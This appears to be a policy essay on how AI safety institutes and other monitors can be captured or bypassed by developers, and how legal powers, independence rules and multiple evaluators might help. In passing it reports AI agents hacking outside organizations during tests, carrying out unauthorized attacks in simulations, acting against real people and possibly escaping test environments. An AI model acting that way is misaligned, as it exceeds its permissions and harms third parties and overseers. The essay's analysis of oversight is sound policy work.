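The model has three levels. At the top is the public or its legislature, which cannot examine the product itself. In the middle is a monitor, and at the bottom is a company that knows more about its product than either of them. Events follow this order:

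1. The public announces what it will give the monitor for proof of a problem.
2. The monitor examines the product. Sometimes it finds proof, and sometimes it finds nothing.
3. If it has proof, the company can offer it a favor for keeping quiet. The public doesn't see the offer.
4. The monitor either reports the proof or says that it found nothing.

The monitor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. When it reports nothing, the public can't tell whether it hid evidence or found none, so the public can't simply punish it for staying silent.

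Suppose an institute finds that a new model gives real help with making a weapon, and the developer would lose 100 in sales if this became known. The developer would spend up to 100 on favors to keep it hidden. Outright bribes are illegal, so it has to offer things such as continued access to its models, the prospect of a job or good relations. These are worth less to the institute than they cost the developer: a favor that costs 100 might be worth only 20.

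Write G for what the developer gains from silence, k for the fraction of a favor's value that reaches the monitor, and w for the monitor's reward for reporting. The monitor reports if

w ≥ k × G.

Here that means a reward of at least 0.2 × 100 = 20. With a reward of 15, the developer could offer favors that cost it 80 and are worth 16 to the institute. If the institute accepted and stayed quiet, it would be better off by 1 and the developer by 20. With a reward of 20 or more, no offer that the developer would want to make is worth more to the institute than the reward.

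For a researcher, the reward could also be credit for an important paper or the satisfaction of having warned people. Suppose the credit is worth 15 to the testers, the satisfaction is worth 10, and a developer offers favors worth 20 for their silence. The testers gain more by publishing the finding. If the government forbids publication, only the 10 remains, and the favors are enough to keep them silent. A ban that officials adopt for honest security reasons can therefore make collusion with developers easier.

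The public can also make favors harder to pass. If a rule against taking jobs with developers cut k to 10 percent, a reward of 10 would be enough. Or the public can reduce what the developer gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole expected legislatures that fear collusion to do this by giving the regulated company weaker incentives, so that less depends on what the regulator reports. By the same logic, developers would gain more from corrupting a stronger AI institute. If an institute's report could block a launch worth 1,000 to the developer, the reward for honesty would have to rise from 20 to 200.

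The figure of 20 percent may be much too low when the favor is continued access to models. A developer gives up little by granting it, but an institute can hardly do its job without it. Suppose that sharing the next model costs the developer 5 and is worth 60 to the institute. The developer then only has to let the institute worry that a harsh report could end its access, and a reward of 20 for reporting would not be enough.

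In other respects the model is too pessimistic. Several testers usually know about a finding, and a developer trying to win them over with jobs would have to satisfy all of them. If favors worth 20 are split among five people, each gets only 4 on average, so a modest reward for each would outweigh the offer. Access is different because it benefits the whole institute at once.

Laffont and Tirole also found that companies have more influence when they want information hidden than when they want it known, because a monitor can help them by hiding it. In AI this favors developers over citizens, who mostly gain from disclosure. This sort of collusion can occur without a secret meeting, as when a manager postpones an embarrassing report until after the next access agreement, which the manager may consider tactful.

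### Is there evidence of capture?

Capture is a monitor's drift toward serving those it monitors instead of the public. The conditions for it exist at both institutes, which recruit from a small field where the developers pay best. Some people have moved between the institutes and the developers. AISI's early staff included researchers from Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic and joined the company in 2025, after she had left the government. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity. The committee that then advised former British ministers on new jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office.

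None of these moves shows that anyone softened a test. Sunak had been out of office for more than a year, and Kelly's new job was on socially useful applications of Anthropic's models. But under the collusion model, it is enough that testers see their predecessors take jobs with developers and hope to do the same, even if nobody makes a deal.

Conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Officials should normally stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year after leaving it, unless their agency decides otherwise. After they leave the government, they may never represent a company before it on a specific case they worked on, though they may usually work for that company. Senior British civil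 servants need approval for many outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and their department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. These rules can't catch a tester who hopes for a future job at OpenAI but hasn't started negotiating for one.

Strict rules can leave a small institute without the experts it needs. If its only specialist in biological weapons came from Anthropic six months ago, a ban on work involving former employers would leave nobody to test Anthropic's next model for biological weapons risks. Even so, a written rule is more predictable than a decision like the American center's abrupt removal of Collin Burns in April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

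Personal investments are easier to deal with, because an official can sell them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, had invested in many AI companies, and when he took the job in 2023 he agreed to sell his personal stakes in those building large models. Companies' spending on politics is harder to control. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. More money would probably improve the tests, which may be what the company wants, but a monitor whose budget depends partly on lobbying by a company it tests has one more reason to keep that company happy.

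Companies can also influence the monitor through politicians who have power over it, as Laffont and Tirole noted of industries and their regulators. The list of donors to President Trump's White House ballroom, which the administration released in October 2025, included Google and Microsoft, which both have testing agreements with the center. Nobody has shown that a donation affected a test, but WilmerHale warns its clients that the new Congress may look into such donations.

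All this is evidence that capture is a risk, but not that it has happened. Some of what AISI has published is evidence against capture. It published an account of Anthropic's Mythos 5 acting against real people, and then one of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carrying out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A captured institute would have had good reason to withhold both accounts, although outsiders had already noticed some of what Mythos 5 did.

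The lack of evidence of capture is only mildly reassuring, since successful collusion leaves no public record. Clear proof would be, for example, a draft report that an institute weakened after a developer threatened to withdraw its next model. An outsider would probably learn about it only from a leak, a successful records request or a subpoena. The Associated Press's two sources on the American center had left the government but still asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals against people who work there now.

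## Would legal powers, independence or rival monitors repair the weaknesses?

A developer can refuse to show AISI a model, and a minister can end its work on a particular danger. US officials stopped most of the American center's reports without changing any law. Reformers have proposed giving a public body legal powers over developers, protecting it from its own government, or adding other monitors alongside it. The European Union has tried legal powers, so there is now a little evidence of what they achieve.

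### What the EU AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If those don't settle whether the developer has complied, *Article 92* lets the office test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm), particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

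Article 101 backs these demands with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it has its headquarters. Under Article 93 the office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

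The voluntary agreements with AISI and the American center specify little about which version of a model testers get, or how soon. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more precise. A decision demanding access must state the technical means and the deadline. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), its source code and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, so the company can't learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

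The office's remit is also wider than the American center's. The systemic risks include loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, as well as hacking and weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

But the Act doesn't set up a routine test of every frontier model before launch. The office needs one of the two grounds in Article 92 before it can evaluate a model. AISI tests models as part of its ordinary work when developers cooperate.

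### How far the office has used its powers

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned, although the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organizations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and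 was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

| Part of the AI Act | What the AI Office or Commission may do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to developers since 24 August |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with weights or source code if needed | None announced |
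| Article 93 | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer | None announced |

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may fail because the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. If it doesn't, the strongest law on frontier models excludes the testing stage, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began.

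Enforcement may also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and fined it €120 million two years later. AI developers can replace their best model several times in two years. The Commission can move faster in an emergency. The July regulation lets it keep a model off the market before proceedings begin, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the law.

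Legal powers do not supply expertise either. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission must also consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with any developer in the past year, which could shrink the pool further.

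The office has done better at building fire alarms, with channels for complaints, for companies that build products on other firms' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, because a developer's employees can see problems during training that no outsider would know to report.

### Would a regulator hear less than a partner?

The usual objection to legal powers is that a company will tell a regulator less than it tells a partner. The earlier example of ten developers helps show how much loss of candor a government could accept. Each developer gained 10 by taking part and lost 50 if it received a bad report, so only the three safest volunteered. A fine of just over 15 for refusing would bring in all ten, because the riskiest developer has a 50 percent chance of a bad report and so expects to lose 15 by taking part.

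Suppose resentful engineers then help the testers less, so the testers find only a fraction c of the flaws they would have found with willing help. The expected number of bad reports is 2.75 × c, compared with 0.3 under voluntary testing with published results. Compulsory testing therefore finds more as long as c is above 11 percent. But if the institute keeps its results private, nine of the ten developers volunteer, and the expected number under voluntary testing rises to 2.25. Compulsory testing then finds more only if c is above 82 percent.

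Legal powers are most useful against developers that would not otherwise cooperate, and may do harm if the important developers already do. Until September 2026, the leading American companies seemed to cooperate fairly well with AISI. Since then, it has been harder to assume that they will always be free to do so.

The EU's experience so far gives only weak support to the objection that formal powers make companies less frank. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal dialogue the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers to follow if dialogue isn't enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had not voluntarily given the office what it wanted, so the formal requests did not spoil a frank relationship. Nine days after Euronews reported those requests, Anthropic published its candid assessment of what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's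 tests. This is only one case, and Anthropic may become more guarded if proceedings open.

A government can also separate the body that works with developers from the body that penalizes them. American pilots who make a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes their names, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A law for AI could use a similar arrangement. It could require developers to give AISI the finished model by a set date, have another body fine those that miss the date, and limit what AISI may pass on from its conversations with engineers. The law would need an exception for imminent danger, and companies would worry about how broad that exception was.

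### Bills in London and Washington

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a new law would make developers' voluntary agreements with the British institute (AISI) binding and turn it into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later Britain has no such law. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on companies to assess their own models. He said the government had kept AISI's access through talks with the companies and the US government, but he announced no new powers for the institute.

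Ministers are instead considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords. Narayan mentioned ways to identify and report near misses involving AI. But the bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, so its duties would probably fall more on a hospital that uses a model than on the company that built it.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want AISI to have more powers. Their November report lists ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power of access and the lack of any power to stop a release. It also notes that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The government normally answers such reports within two months.

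A British law would be hard to enforce because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which has about 3 percent of the world's economy. The EU's market is about five times as large, so the same condition there would put more pressure on developers. But neither could use a sales condition to get access to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially released only to selected American organizations. If the White House again asked companies to hold a model back, they would also have to choose between breaking a British law and angering their own government. A British power of access would still be useful in ordinary cases, because a company that can now refuse quietly would be openly breaking the law if it did so.

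The bill to write the American center into law, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, does not appear to have passed either house. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to change the center's purpose in a press release, but developers could still refuse to hand over their models unless it also required them to.

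### What Trump v. Slaughter did to fixed terms

The United States traditionally shielded agencies from politics by putting a board in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court largely ended this on 29 June 2026, when it held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) violates the Constitution, and overruled a 1935 precedent.

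The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the FTC powers that the Court counted as executive: making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies on behalf of the United States. More generally, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out an order from Congress "against private parties". The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the institution's distinct history.

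Giving an AI institute power over developers would probably make it less independent of the president. If Congress let a board demand models and fine developers for refusing, the president could very likely dismiss its members at will, because the board would be acting against private parties. A board that only tested volunteered models and published the results would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, but even that claim is doubtful. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, such as a center director appointed by the commerce secretary.

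Congress can still make rules about how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, quorums, and supermajority votes. Suppose an institute had a five-member board with at most three members from one party. If Congress made publication automatic after 90 days and required four votes to withhold a report, the majority party would need at least one vote from the other side to suppress a finding. A president could get around this by leaving the minority's seats empty, so the law should also say that a board without enough members can't withhold anything.

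Britain has no equivalent obstacle, because Parliament can protect whomever it likes. It has done so for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official economic forecasts. The finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss the members who run it, and the law requires at least two forecasts a year. The law didn't stop the government from announcing large tax cuts without a forecast in September 2022, but people had come to expect one, so its absence became part of the scandal. Reports from AISI on a fixed timetable could create the same expectation.

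### Budgets and a duty to publish

A protected budget addresses the separate risk that a government will underfund an institute it doesn't like. Congress could pay for the center through a levy on developers instead of an annual vote. If developers' American sales came to $50 billion a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $50 million, five times the center's present budget. Companies would have less influence over a compulsory levy than over a budget that depends partly on their lobbying.

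In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to request the next installment. Funding outside the annual budget protects an agency from Congress, but not from a head the president has chosen to shrink it.

A duty to publish looks more promising in the United States. It would address the halt in the center's reports, and *Slaughter* left Congress free to prescribe procedures. The law could require a short unclassified summary of every evaluation, with the dangerous details in a secret annex for members of Congress. If officials withheld even the summary, they would have to publish the model's name, the date of the test and the legal reason for withholding it. A court can order an agency to do what the law plainly requires, whereas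 Protect Democracy has to argue about exemptions record by record in its lawsuit.

Even if the law required an institute to publish its test results, a government that wanted less bad news could tell it to run fewer tests, unless the law also set a minimum.

### A second opinion on secret tests

The Federation of American Scientists wants an outside check on the National Security Agency (NSA), which both sets and applies the secret standard for hacking skill under Executive Order 14409. It proposes that the Defense Department name federally funded research centers as assessors. These centers are private or university organizations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The government would still make the final decision.

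The research centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and hacking. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The federation compares the plan to the government's approval process for cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service before officials authorize it. Cloud companies pay their own assessors, however, so assessors under the proposed plan would be more independent of the companies they assess.

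It would be less well protected from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. The NSA also sponsors one of the federation's candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center that has worked for the agency for decades may still catch a technical error, but it has little reason to embarrass its main customer. Congress could reduce the problem by having another department choose the assessor, or by requiring the report to go straight to the intelligence committees.

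The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. If the NSA had a model for 30 days and the assessor needed 10 of those days, the agency would lose a third of its testing time. Having the assessor check the benchmark and threshold once, before any model arrives, would avoid most of this delay. Citizens would still have nothing to read. The federation does also want NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early, which would at least let companies see why they had been left out.

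### METR and other private evaluators

Private evaluators don't take orders from ministers. Anthropic gave one of them, the nonprofit METR, access to internal data, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

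METR also criticized Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. On 10 November the company said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that outside criticism may have influenced the statement, but the company gave a different reason in the filing and may already have been preparing it.

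METR's public correction of Anthropic's risk report is more pointed than those the institutes have usually made. But METR could make it only because Anthropic gave it access, and it has no more legal right than AISI to see the next model. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, since rivals would benefit from learning how to speed up AI research. Still, readers have to trust a conclusion whose best evidence they can't see, much as they do with AISI's private tests.

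Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help the private AI testing industry grow. AISI would help set the requirements for evaluating AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. This could relieve the shortage of testers, but a firm that developers choose and pay has a reason to please them.

Evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are paid can affect what they report. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in which some factories instead had auditors who were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those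 auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. Spot checks might work less well for AI, because a model's hidden abilities are harder to recheck than pollution, but random assignment and a central fund would be easy to copy.

### When several monitors help

More monitors catch more flaws only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three of them each miss a dangerous skill 30 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only

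0.3³ = 2.7 percent

of the time. Now suppose they use the same software, and an error in it hides the skill from all of them 20 percent of the time. Each still misses it 30 percent of the time overall, but all three miss it together about 20 percent of the time. The second and third monitors have then added very little.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI's Inspect software to become the standard for institutes, private firms and developers. A common standard would cut costs but make shared errors more likely. Evaluators could reduce that risk by repeating the most important tests with different tools and staff.

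A monitor may also relax because it expects others to catch what it misses. Suppose extra care costs an institute £1 million, raises its chance of finding a flaw from 40 to 70 percent, and prevents £10 million of harm if it succeeds. If the institute works alone, the extra care has an expected benefit of £3 million. If another monitor already finds the flaw 70 percent of the time, the extra care matters only in the other 30 percent of cases. Its expected benefit falls to £900,000, which is less than it costs, so a finance ministry would cut it. The two monitors together would then find the flaw 82 percent of the time, instead of 91 percent if both were careful.

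Monitors are more likely to correct one another when they benefit from finding someone else's mistakes. METR had that incentive when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. It is also due to review AISI's past evaluations, so a private body would be checking a public one. But private evaluators and institutes both depend on developers' goodwill for access, and a company could drop whichever it found harshest. Giving several monitors a legal right of access would remove that threat more reliably than adding more monitors that depend on voluntary access.

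### What aviation adds

Several of these remedies have existed in aviation for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes but doesn't regulate airlines or aircraft makers. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1975, largely so that it could criticize the department's regulators. The board can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings. It can't order anyone to act on them, but the transportation secretary must respond to its recommendations to the department within 90 days.

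The board also shows that an investigator with legal powers can work closely with companies. It routinely asks the manufacturer and the airline to lend engineers to an investigation, because the companies know the aircraft best. It keeps their lawyers out and retains control of the conclusions.

An AI institute designed like the NTSB would face two difficulties that the NTSB doesn't. First, an airliner crash is obvious, but people harmed by an AI model may never find out, and Britain imposes no general duty on developers to report incidents. Second, the NTSB makes recommendations to the FAA, which can ground a plane, but AISI has no such regulator to persuade. AI investigators do have the advantage that they can rerun the same model thousands of times, if the developer gives them the model and the records.

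The board's independence is less secure than it was. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. President Trump dismissed its vice chairman in May 2025, and *Slaughter* has put the other members' legal protection against dismissal in doubt.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a company's own tests. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the agency while the company pays them. The FAA eventually delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing made flight-control software called MCAS about four times as powerful, and the FAA officials deciding on pilot training did not learn of the change. A fault in a single sensor could make MCAS push the plane's nose down. This happened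 on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

Other countries' regulators had largely accepted the FAA's judgment of the Boeing 737 MAX, so although many authorities had approved the plane, it had undergone only one main examination, much of which its maker carried out. After the second crash, they stopped relying on the FAA's judgment. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Europe's regulator then did its own review before letting the plane fly again. The institutes' network could fail in the same way if small institutes accepted AISI's result without checking it and AISI had taken most of its evidence from the developer.

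The comparison is imperfect. The FAA had detailed standards and about five years to certify the MAX, and Boeing couldn't sell the plane without its approval. AI developers can launch in Britain or the United States without government approval, and testers may have five days. Aviation's problem was worse in one respect, because the FAA had handed over work it was responsible for, while AISI still runs its own tests. That could change if institutes come to rely on safety cases that developers write. An institute would then have to choose for itself which of the company's tests to repeat, and insist on being told about any change to the model after those tests.
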